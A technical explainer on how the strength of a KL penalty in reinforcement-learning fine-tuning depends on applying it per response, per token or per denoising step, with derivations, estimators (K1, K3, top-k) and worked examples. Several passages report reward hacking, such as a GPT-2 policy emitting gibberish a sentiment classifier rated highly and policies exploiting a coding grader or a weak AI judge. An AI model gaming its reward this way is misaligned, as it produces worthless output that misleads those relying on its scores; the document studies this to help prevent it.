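# How the strength of a KL penalty depends on whether it is applied per response, per token or per denoising step

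## What a KL penalty is and how it divides over actions

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it late in training, once a language model can already write text or an image generator can already draw pictures. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is called the reward. The reward can come from a program that checks an answer, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which outputs people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the three steps of the best-known recipe: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model.

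A KL penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward when the policy moves away from a reference policy. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, but it can also change slowly during training. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026), for example, uses a running average of the policy's own past weights. A single coefficient, β, scales the penalty. How strong the penalty is at a given β depends on whether the code treats a whole response, a token (a word or piece of a word) or a denoising step as one action, and on how it adds up the penalties across actions.

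### Why training penalises movement

A policy trained only to maximise reward tends to find worthless outputs that score well, which is called reward hacking. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a GPT-2 language model to continue passages from novels, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the policy continued passage after passage with the same string, which begins "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness only made the gibberish more varied. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to preserve variety and partly to keep the policy in the range of text where the reward model's scores were still meaningful. The penalty was also part of the task definition, because their human raters judged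 only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The damage is usually more gradual. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained policies against smaller imitations of it. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell, while its score from the imitation kept rising.

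The other worry is that fine-tuning makes the model lose abilities it already had. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicts how much the model forgets of its old tasks. Lambert gives an R² of 0.96 for this relation.

Distance from the reference therefore matters, but it is less settled whether a penalty is a good way to control it. Gao and colleagues found that their penalty had no more effect than stopping training early, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to other settings. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a much stronger effect on coding problems with an exploitable grader. A penalty with weight 0.05 cut the rate of hacking from 49.8% to zero, but it also removed most of the gain in accuracy (45.4% without the penalty, 40.7% with it,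 38.0% before any training). Yet when *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried weights from 0.001 to 0.1 against a weak AI judge, every policy hacked the judge to a similar degree. Both experiments included a weight of 0.05. They differ in model, task and grader, so the contrast cannot isolate the effect of the penalty's form, but it is a reason not to infer much from the weight alone.

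A KL penalty also pulls the policy toward the reference model's flaws. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a setting in which training on its own reduced hacking below the base model's level. Raising β to 0.3 removed that improvement and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

### The objective

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, $r(x,y)$ for the reward, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy. Training looks for the policy that maximises

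$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

that is, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A KL of one nat means that the policy gives its own responses, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times the probability that the reference gives them. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and the version used here, called reverse KL, averages over samples from the trained policy. Lambert notes that it penalizes the policy heavily for putting a lot of probability on outputs that are unlikely under the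 reference.

The problem has an exact solution, if one imagines a policy flexible enough to represent any distribution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In this formula, β is the amount of reward that the penalty subtracts for each nat of divergence from the reference. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and one earns β more reward, the optimal policy produces that one about 2.7 times as often. Reward and β affect the policy only through their ratio, so a developer who doubles every reward has to double β as well to keep the same policy.

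A KL penalty with coefficient β does not cap the policy's total KL. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of KL, which made the models hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore varied β during training to reach a chosen KL. Reporting β alone does not give a policy's deviation budget, which is the total KL it can or does reach under a given penalty.

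### From whole responses to tokens

The KL in the objective compares distributions over whole responses, which makes it a sequence-level KL. A language model, though, writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, the tokens already written. At each prefix the policy and the reference have their own distributions over the next token, and the KL between those two is the token-level KL. The chain rule connects the two quantities. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state it this way (with the prompt left out for brevity):

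$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

The proof takes two lines. The logarithm turns the ratio of two products into a sum, so the left side equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\right].$$

For a fixed prefix, the average of its term over the next token $y_t$ is the token-level KL by definition. Averaging this KL over prefixes gives the right side.

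The prefixes have to be sampled from the trained policy, because prefixes from the reference or an old data set would give a different total. For example, two models may agree almost everywhere but differ sharply after one unusual opening. How much that difference adds to the total depends on how often the trained policy writes that opening.

By the chain rule, a KL penalty on whole responses has exactly the same value as a penalty on tokens if the code adds up all the token terms along responses sampled from the current policy, which much training code does not do.

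### Two tokens, two prices

Take a response of exactly two tokens, each either "yes" or "no". The reference gives each word a probability of 0.5. The trained policy says "yes" with probability 0.9, whatever came before. The KL for one token is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.529-0.161=0.368\text{ nats}.$$

By the chain rule, the KL for the whole response is 0.736 nats, and computing it directly over the four possible responses gives the same figure. If the code averages over tokens instead of summing, the result is 0.368. With β = 0.1 and the same policy, the summed penalty subtracts 0.074 from the reward and the averaged penalty subtracts 0.037.

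The penalty per nat affects which policy training favors. If each "yes" earns a reward of 0.22 and β stays at 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy gives "yes" odds of 9 to 1 under the summed penalty, which is the 0.9 policy. Averaging over two tokens halves the penalty per nat, so the odds become 81 to 1.

| How the code combines the token terms | Price of one nat of total KL | Optimal probability of "yes" | Total KL at that optimum |
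|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.74 nats |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.988 | 1.25 nats |

Both runs would report β = 0.1, but one would move 70% further from the reference, measured in nats. The second column shows the effective coefficient, which is the penalty on one nat of total KL relative to one unit of raw reward, after all averaging and rescaling. Under the same averaging rule, the nominal and effective coefficients differ by a factor of two with two tokens and by a factor of a thousand with a thousand tokens.

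### Estimating the penalty

Nobody can sum over every possible response, and even the exact token-level KL requires a sum over the vocabulary at each position (50,257 tokens for GPT-2). Training code usually works from samples. The policy writes a response, both models report the probability of each token in it, and the code computes an estimate from those probabilities. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared the estimators that most code still uses. With $w_t=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})/\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})$, the two that matter here are

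$$\text{K1}_t=-\log w_t,\qquad \text{K3}_t=(w_t-1)-\log w_t .$$

K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL. It is correct on average but noisy, and it is negative whenever the reference gives the sampled token a higher probability than the policy does. K3 adds $w_t-1$ to K1. This term averages to zero under the policy's own samples, so K3 is also correct on average, and K3 is never negative because $\log w_t$ never exceeds $w_t-1$.

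In the two-token example, a "yes" gives K1 = 0.588 and K3 = 0.143, and a "no" gives K1 = −1.609 and K3 = 2.391. Weighted by the policy's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, both average 0.368. K3 is much less noisy than K1 when the two models are close, but this advantage shrinks as they move apart. Schulman tested two bell curves with a true KL of 0.005 and found that the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for K1 and 1.42 times for K3. At a true KL of 0.5, it was 2 times the true value for K1 and 1.7 times for K3. In the two-token example, where the policy has moved a long way on each token, K3 is slightly noisier than K1, with a standard deviation of 0.67 nats against 0.66.

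*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two places to put the estimate. KL in the reward subtracts β times the estimate from the reward as a plain number. If a response scores 0.8, its K1 terms sum to 2 nats and β is 0.1, the learning algorithm makes the response more or less likely as if it had scored 0.6. Ziegler and colleagues did this with K1. KL in the loss leaves the reward unchanged, adds β times the estimate to the quantity that training minimises, and differentiates it directly with respect to the model's weights. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, does this with K3.

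The choice changes what the model learns. Two runs can log identical KL values and still update the weights in different directions, because differentiating an accurate estimate of the KL does not necessarily give an accurate estimate of its gradient. Differentiating K1, for example, gives a gradient that averages to zero.

### Denoising steps as actions

Diffusion models, which produce most AI-generated images, start from random noise and reach a picture through a chain of steps. In the version suited to reinforcement learning, each step takes the current noisy image and samples a slightly cleaner one from a distribution that the network specifies. This is formally the same as choosing a token, with the current noisy image as the prefix and the next image as the action. The per-step KL is the KL between the policy's and the reference's distributions over the next image. The proof of the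 chain rule doesn't require the actions to be tokens, so the KL over the whole chain is again the expected sum of the per-step KLs. Unlike the tokens in a response, the intermediate images are not part of the final output, so the KL over the chain can differ from the KL over final images.

### What the decomposition can change

The action decomposition is the choice of what counts as one action. This choice, together with the rules for adding and differentiating, can change a penalty in four ways.

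One difference is scale, as in the two-token example, where dividing by the number of actions reduced the penalty per nat. Another is the gradient. An early token affects which prefixes the policy reaches later, and therefore how much KL it accumulates there. A penalty on the whole response includes this effect in the early token's gradient. The token-level loss that Zhang and Ba favour for reasoning models omits it, even when the logged total KL is the same.

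Decompositions also differ in which deviations they penalize. A text response contains the same information as its sequence of tokens, so any deviation in one also appears in the other. For images, a penalty on each denoising step penalizes a change in the intermediate steps even if the final images stay the same, while a penalty on only the final image does not.

A single coefficient $\beta$ on the total KL applies the same penalty to ten nats whether they are concentrated on a few decisive tokens or spread over a thousand. *Se-DPO* (2026), a method for learning from pairs of better and worse responses, instead gives each token position its own $\beta_t$. A smaller $\beta_t$ lets the policy move further from the reference at that token, so the designer has to decide which tokens should have more freedom.

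## The case for one penalty on the whole response

Human raters judge whole texts. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, asked labelers to pick the best of four possible continuations of a passage. A program that checks the answer to a maths problem also returns one verdict per solution. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the whole response should count as the action, because only the whole response earns a reward. Nothing outside the model changes the text between tokens either, whereas a video game reacts after every move. The next state is the old text plus the chosen token. The problem therefore reduces to what reinforcement learning researchers call a bandit, with one situation (the prompt), one choice (the response) and one reward.

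If the reward covers a whole response, the penalty should too. For each sampled response, training then uses a single number,

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

When the penalty applies to the whole response, each nat of sequence-level KL lowers the objective by β, whether the response is a one-line answer or a long proof. As long as nothing rescales the reward, the effective coefficient is β.

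### Deriving the optimal policy

The earlier formula for the optimal policy left out a constant. Dividing by the sum over all responses supplies it:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

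Now put this expression for $r$ into the objective. The reference terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}).$$

The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and the last KL is zero only when $\pi=\pi^{*}$. So $\pi^{*}$ is the only optimum, and any other policy's objective is lower by β times its KL from $\pi^{*}$.

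Statisticians call $\pi^{*}$ an exponentially tilted version of the reference. The derivation doesn't involve tokens, so it works for any kind of output. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for images and molecules. It also restates an old way to sample from $\pi^{*}$ without training, which is to draw an output from the reference and keep it with probability $\exp((r-r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the reward. The kept outputs follow $\pi^{*}$ exactly. When β is small, almost every output is rejected, so the method is usually too wasteful to use, but it makes the formula easy to work with by hand.

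### A ceiling that ignores length

Suppose the reward always lies between 0 and 1. The reference policy pays no penalty, so its penalised score is just its average reward. The optimal policy must do at least as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r].$$

Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\beta}.$$

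The bound does not depend on the number of tokens. It holds for any policy whose penalised score is at least as good as the reference's, whether or not training has finished. A failed training run can fall below the reference on that score, so β does not strictly cap the KL. If rewards span a width of $R$ instead of 1, the bound becomes $R/\beta$, but many reward models have no fixed range.

Take a task with a pass/fail reward (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) on which the reference passes 10% of the time, and set β = 0.5. Draw 1,000 responses from the reference and apply the sampling rule. All 100 passes survive. Each of the 900 fails survives with probability $e^{-2}=0.135$, which leaves about 122. The optimal pass rate is therefore 100 out of 222, or 0.451. Because the tilt treats all passes alike and all fails alike, the KL over whole responses equals the KL between the two pass rates:

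$$0.451\log\frac{0.451}{0.1}+0.549\log\frac{0.549}{0.9}=0.679-0.271=0.408\text{ nats}.$$

A smaller β buys a higher pass rate, but the cost soon levels off.

| β | Ceiling 1/β (nats) | Optimal pass rate | Total KL at the optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.232 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.451 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.858 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

As β approaches zero, the optimal policy produces only passing responses, each ten times as often as the reference did. Every log-ratio is then ln 10, so the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2.30 nats for any β, whether the responses have 20 tokens or 20,000. Spread evenly, 2.30 nats is 0.115 nats per token for the short responses and about 0.0001 for the long ones. A defender of the whole-response penalty would consider this correct, because the change in pass rate is the same at both lengths and so the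 penalty should be too.

### Regrouping the tokens

The summed penalty also doesn't depend on how the response is divided into actions. The log-ratio of any sequence of tokens, from a pair to the complete response, is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. In the earlier yes/no example, the policy writes "yes yes" with probability 0.81 and the reference with probability 0.25. Treated as one action, the pair has a log-ratio of 1.176, which is twice the 0.588 for a single "yes". The expected total is 0.736 nats whether the two tokens count as one action or two. With the same two models, an average over actions would be 0.368 nats if each token is an action and 0.736 nats if the pair is one action.

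This invariance holds for different groupings of one string of tokens. But a single text can correspond to several strings. A model might write "2024" as one token, or as "20" followed by "24", and a reader would see no difference. Code that adds up token log-ratios measures the KL over strings, and that can exceed the KL over texts. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, give the exact relation for a similar case, in which a language-model agent can issue the same command in several wordings. Applied to texts, it is

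$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{strings}}=\mathrm{KL}_{\text{texts}}+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{strings given the text})\big].$$

Suppose both models write "2024" equally often, but the reference uses the single token 90% of the time and the policy only 50%. For that piece of text, the last term is $0.5\log(0.5/0.9)+0.5\log(0.5/0.1)=0.51$ nats, which the penalty includes even though readers can't see the difference.

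The excess disappears at the optimum if the reward depends only on the text. The policy then gains nothing by changing how it splits a text into tokens, so the optimal policy gives each way of splitting a given text the same probability as the reference does, and the last term is zero. Mu and colleagues note that this no longer holds when the reward depends on the tokens themselves, or when later rewards are discounted according to length.

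*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the stronger complaint that rare words get a higher total penalty because tokenizers split them into more pieces. More pieces do not by themselves raise the total. If each word can be split into tokens in only one way, the log-ratios of its pieces add up to the log-ratio of the word, however many pieces there are. The total rises only if the two models assign different probabilities to the word or to the ways of splitting it.

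### Early use

The whole-response objective is older than large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to predict the next note of a melody, then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of music theory. To preserve what the network had learned from real melodies, they used KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent earns reward while staying close to a prior policy. Their objective for a complete sequence was the expected reward divided by a constant $c$, minus the KL from the original network. Maximising this is the same as using β = $c$. They then split the KL into one term per note because their learning algorithm chose notes one at a time.

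Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to GPT-2 in 2019, again as the log-ratio of the whole response. When they targeted a particular KL, they set it for the whole 24-token continuation, at 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment.

KL penalties applied at each token add up to one penalty on the whole response when later rewards are not discounted. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the environment for OpenAI's InstructGPT as a bandit, but says the code added a KL penalty at each token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) follows the same recipe, adding the reward model's score at the last token and −β times the token's own log-ratio at every token. Without discounting, these terms sum to exactly $R(x,y)$. Lambert explains that implementations usually do not discount later rewards, so the algorithm treats all tokens as part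 of the same action. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that human ratings were best with a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. By the bound above, a coefficient of 0.02 limits the optimal policy's KL divergence to at most 50 nats per unit of reward gained.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula for $r$ in terms of the optimum $\pi^{*}$ to derive DPO, a training method that needs no reinforcement learning. In a standard model of human choice, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms cancel, and the difference in reward is β times the gap between the responses' log-ratios. DPO adjusts the policy until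 these gaps predict the raters' choices. Its β multiplies the log-ratio of a whole response, with no division by length.

Whole-response penalties are still in use. *UpSkill* (2026), a method for training models to give more varied answers, subtracts β times the summed log-ratio from a reward for correctness.

### The noise objection

A long response has many token log-ratios, and their sum can vary a lot from one sample to the next. Training then multiplies that sum by the gradient of every token's log-probability, so an odd word choice in one paragraph affects the update for the tokens in every other paragraph. Shah and colleagues show that with K1 in the reward, the gradient is still correct on average, but that helps little if each batch is mostly noise. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives this variance as its reason for replacing the sequence-level KL with an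 easier approximation.

Defenders answer with a baseline, an amount subtracted from the reward that reduces noise without changing the average gradient. Ahmadian and colleagues use a leave-one-out baseline. The policy writes $k$ responses to the same prompt, and the code compares each penalised reward with the mean of the others:

$$A_i=R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R(x,y_j).$$

The baseline for response $i$ does not use response $i$, which keeps the gradient unbiased. The cost is the extra writing.

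The formula for the optimum shows why this can work well. At $\pi^{*}$, the penalised reward $R(x,y)$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response. In the pass/fail example, a pass gets $1-0.5\times1.506=0.247$ and a fail gets $0+0.5\times0.494=0.247$. The log-ratios still vary between responses, but the differences in reward and penalty cancel, so every $A_i$ is zero. At the start of training, the log-ratios are all zero because the policy and the reference are the same model. Problems arise between these two points, when the wording shifts in ways unrelated to the reward.

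Tang and Munos describe another way to reduce noise in the gradient. The log-ratios of earlier tokens are already fixed when the policy picks token $t$, so they add only noise to that token's gradient. Dropping them removes almost half the terms and leaves the average gradient unchanged. Reducing the noise further is difficult because good baselines are hard to compute for individual tokens.

Ahmadian and colleagues also argue that the concern about noise comes from experiments on models with random or weak starting weights. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, which should make erratic updates rarer. They compared methods on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on a dialogue data set (HH), and GPT-4 judged each output against a reference response. PPO, the standard algorithm at the time, uses a second network to predict the remaining reward at each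 token.

| Method | What counts as an action | TL;DR, Pythia model | HH, Pythia model | HH, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, four samples | Response | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Simple policy gradient, moving-average baseline | Response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Simple policy gradient, learned baseline | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

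The two middle rows are the closest comparison, and they differ by only 0.3 to 3 percentage points, so treating the response as one action did no harm. The large gap to PPO is harder to interpret, because PPO differs in several other ways and its Llama model wrote unusually short replies (16.5 tokens on average, against 60.6 for the leave-one-out method). All four methods also subtract the same summed KL, so the results compare ways of learning from the penalty and don't test a different penalty per nat.

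Noise did more harm to a method that keeps only the best-ranked response to each prompt. With β = 0.1, this method ended at the same KL as the leave-one-out method, but at 0.25 and above it earned less reward and moved further from the reference. Ahmadian and colleagues suggest that a heavier penalty can change which response ranks first. Their dialogue models wrote responses averaging about 100 tokens or fewer, so these experiments don't show how well a leave-one-out baseline works on responses of many thousands of tokens.

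## The case for a penalty at each token

At every position in a response, the training code can read the full next-token distributions of both the policy and the reference. A whole-response log-ratio uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens and leaves out those of the alternatives. Supporters of a token-level penalty want to use this extra information and correct each difference between the distributions at the position where it occurs.

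A penalty at each token gives much more frequent guidance than the reward does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward model's score usually comes only at the end of a response, so a response of 1,000 tokens gets one score but allows 1,000 comparisons with the reference model.

The InstructGPT recipe also penalises every token, but the per-token terms add up to one penalty on the whole response. The token-level approach instead differentiates each token's KL separately and ignores that token's effect on later tokens.

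### The GRPO penalty

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, in which the policy writes a group of $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ to each question. The penalty in its objective is

$$-\beta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\big[\,w_{i,t}-1-\log w_{i,t}\,\big],\qquad w_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}.$$

The bracket is K3 for one token. The inner sum and $1/|y_i|$ average it over the tokens of a response, and $1/G$ averages the result over the group. So β is the penalty for each nat of average KL per token, not of total KL. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04, 64 responses per question and a limit of 1,024 tokens. In a 1,000-token response, each token's K3 therefore had a weight of 0.04/1,000 = 0.00004 before averaging over the group.

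Differentiating K3 gives every token its own correction. The penalty lowers a token's probability if the policy makes it more likely than the reference does, and raises it otherwise. In the yes/no example, a sampled "yes" gets a downward push of 0.44 and a sampled "no" gets an upward push of 4. Zhang and Ba show that, on average, these pushes follow the gradient of the forward KL, which averages over the reference's distribution instead of the policy's.

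*DeepSeekMath* moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss to keep GRPO's advantage calculation simple. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and assigns the result to every token in the response.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that a KL penalty at each token may discourage the long chains of reasoning that training is supposed to produce. PPO puts the penalty in the reward at each token and then maximises the total, so a longer response can accumulate a larger penalty. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) raises the same concern but keeps the penalty in the reward and adds a bonus for length, which consistently led to longer responses and better reasoning. This doesn't show how much the penalty had limited length, since a bonus for length would probably lengthen responses anyway. The KL of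 the whole-response optimum also has an upper bound that does not depend on length. The concern applies to policies that differ a little from the reference at every token, whether or not the difference earns any reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* writes the penalty differently from *DeepSeekMath*. It puts the probability ratio of the whole output into K3, with no sum over tokens and no division by length. Code that followed this formula exactly would apply a different penalty from *DeepSeekMath*'s at the same β. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy, because the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of training steps. Each replacement resets the KL to zero, so the penalty no longer measures distance from the original model.

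### Leaving out later tokens

Zhang and Ba argue that penalising a token for the divergence of everything after it does not help reasoning models, because their responses are long and their rewards are reliable.

Suppose a model working on a maths problem writes "Wait", spends 5,000 tokens on an approach that the reference rarely takes, and reaches the right answer. The sequence-level penalty penalises "Wait" for the divergence over all of those tokens, while a token-level penalty penalises it only for how far the model's next-token distribution at that point differs from the reference's.

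If a program checks the answer correctly, the penalty isn't needed to guard against reward-model errors, and an unusual route to the answer isn't suspicious. This part of the argument fails when the model can exploit the checker, as in the coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*.

Zhang and Ba acknowledge that the sequence-level version looks more correct for the standard objective. It gives that objective's exact gradient. Their version does not, so with it the formula for $\pi^*$ no longer describes the policy that training should reach. They still use a small penalty (β = 0.001 on the average token-level KL) because they found that training all the model's weights without one led to collapse.

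### The top-k estimator

K1 and K3 estimate the KL using only the token that the policy sampled. The exact token-level KL uses the whole distribution, but storing that distribution at every position takes a lot of memory, since modern vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Zhang and Ba's estimator calculates the KL exactly for the $k$ most likely tokens, which hold most of the probability, and estimates the rest by sampling.

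Take a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04, and the reference gives them 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The true KL is 0.042 nats. With $k=2$, the estimator works as follows:

1. Select the two tokens that the policy finds likeliest, A and B.
2. Add up their exact contributions: $0.6\log(0.6/0.5)+0.3\log(0.3/0.3)=0.109$.
3. Draw one extra token from the others in proportion to the policy's probabilities. This gives C 60% of the time and D 40% of the time.
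4. Multiply the drawn token's log-ratio by 0.1, the total probability of C and D. The result is −0.051 for C and −0.092 for D.
5. Add this to the exact part. The estimate is 0.058 or 0.018, and the average is 0.042.

The estimate's standard deviation is 0.02 nats, compared with 0.26 for K1. Without the sampled part, the estimate would always be 0.109, which is far too high. The extra token is separate from the one in the response because that token would fall outside the top two only 10% of the time.

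This gives an accurate value, but the gradient needs one more correction. The derivative of $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the derivative of $\pi$ multiplied by the log-ratio plus one. Over the whole vocabulary, the "plus one" parts cancel because probabilities always add up to one. They don't cancel over the top $k$ alone, and the sampled part does not supply the missing pieces. Zhang and Ba therefore subtract

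$$\Delta=\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\big[\pi(j)-\mathrm{sg}(\pi(j))\big],$$

where sg tells the code to treat a quantity as a constant. Δ is always zero, but its derivative removes the error. Without it, training would also push probability from the top $k$ tokens toward unlikely ones.

Zhang and Ba tested the estimator on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to answer questions with a search engine. All the runs below used a moving average of the policy as the reference, and the top-k runs used $k=32$.

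| KL term in the loss | Average accuracy on seven data sets |
|---|---|
| K3 on sampled tokens | 34.8% |
| Top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Top-k reverse KL, with the push toward unlikely tokens | 42.5% |
| Top-k forward KL | 42.3% |
| Top-k forward KL, without the sampled part | 42.2% |

Low variance does not explain all of these gains. The unbiased reverse KL was only 1.6 points better than K3, and the large improvement came from deliberately restoring the push toward unlikely tokens. The forward KL comparison is better evidence for using full distributions, since K3's gradient also follows the forward KL on average. But Zhang and Ba halved the learning rate for top-k forward KL in these experiments, which may account for part of the difference. The sampled part made almost no difference at $k=32$.

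### Token-level preference optimisation

Researchers had already tried to control KL token by token in preference training. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) responded to a problem they saw in DPO. When they used DPO to train GPT-2 Large on film reviews, the model's KL from the reference grew much faster on dispreferred responses than on preferred ones. DPO adjusts the log-ratios of the two responses but does not control the full next-token distributions along them.

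Their method, TDPO, measures the forward KL at each position of a response $y$ and adds up the results:

$$D(y)=\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

The responses come from a fixed data set, not from the policy, so the chain rule does not turn $D$ into a sequence-level KL. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the final version of the loss is

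$$-\log\sigma\Big(u-\alpha\beta\big[D(y_l)-\mathrm{sg}(D(y_w))\big]\Big),$$

where σ is the logistic function and $u$ is DPO's own term, β times the gap between the two log-ratios. The policy can lower this loss by widening the gap or by staying closer to the reference along the rejected response. The code treats $D(y_w)$ as a constant, because differentiating it would encourage the policy to move away from the reference along the preferred response. The extra setting α controls the strength of the new term. Zeng and colleagues chose 0.5 after finding that higher values made the reward hard to improve.

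On the HH dialogue data, TDPO reached an accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 59.4% for DPO. Its responses were also more varied, with an entropy of 4.9 compared with 3.2. A version of DPO with forward KL but no token-level term reached an entropy of 4.7 but an accuracy of only 54.7%. Most of the added variety may therefore come from using forward KL, so the gain in accuracy is better evidence for TDPO's own changes.

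*TokenRatio* (2026) moves the preference to the token level. It assumes that a preference between two responses carries information about each step of writing them, and trains a score for every next token.

### Token-level values for a whole-response objective

A per-token method can still account for later tokens. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) keeps the standard objective and learns an action value, $Q$, for each token. This is the reward that the model can expect after choosing the token, minus the KL penalties on the tokens that follow. Without discounting, the method (KLQ) applies the same β per nat of total KL as a whole-response penalty does.

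At the optimum, the policy already contains this information:

$$Q(s,y_t)=V(s)+\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y_t\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the prompt together with the tokens already written, and $V(s)$ is the value of that position before the choice. In the yes/no example with β = 0.1 and the summed penalty, the log-ratios of "yes" and "no" differ by 2.197. Multiplied by β, this is 0.22, exactly the reward for saying "yes".

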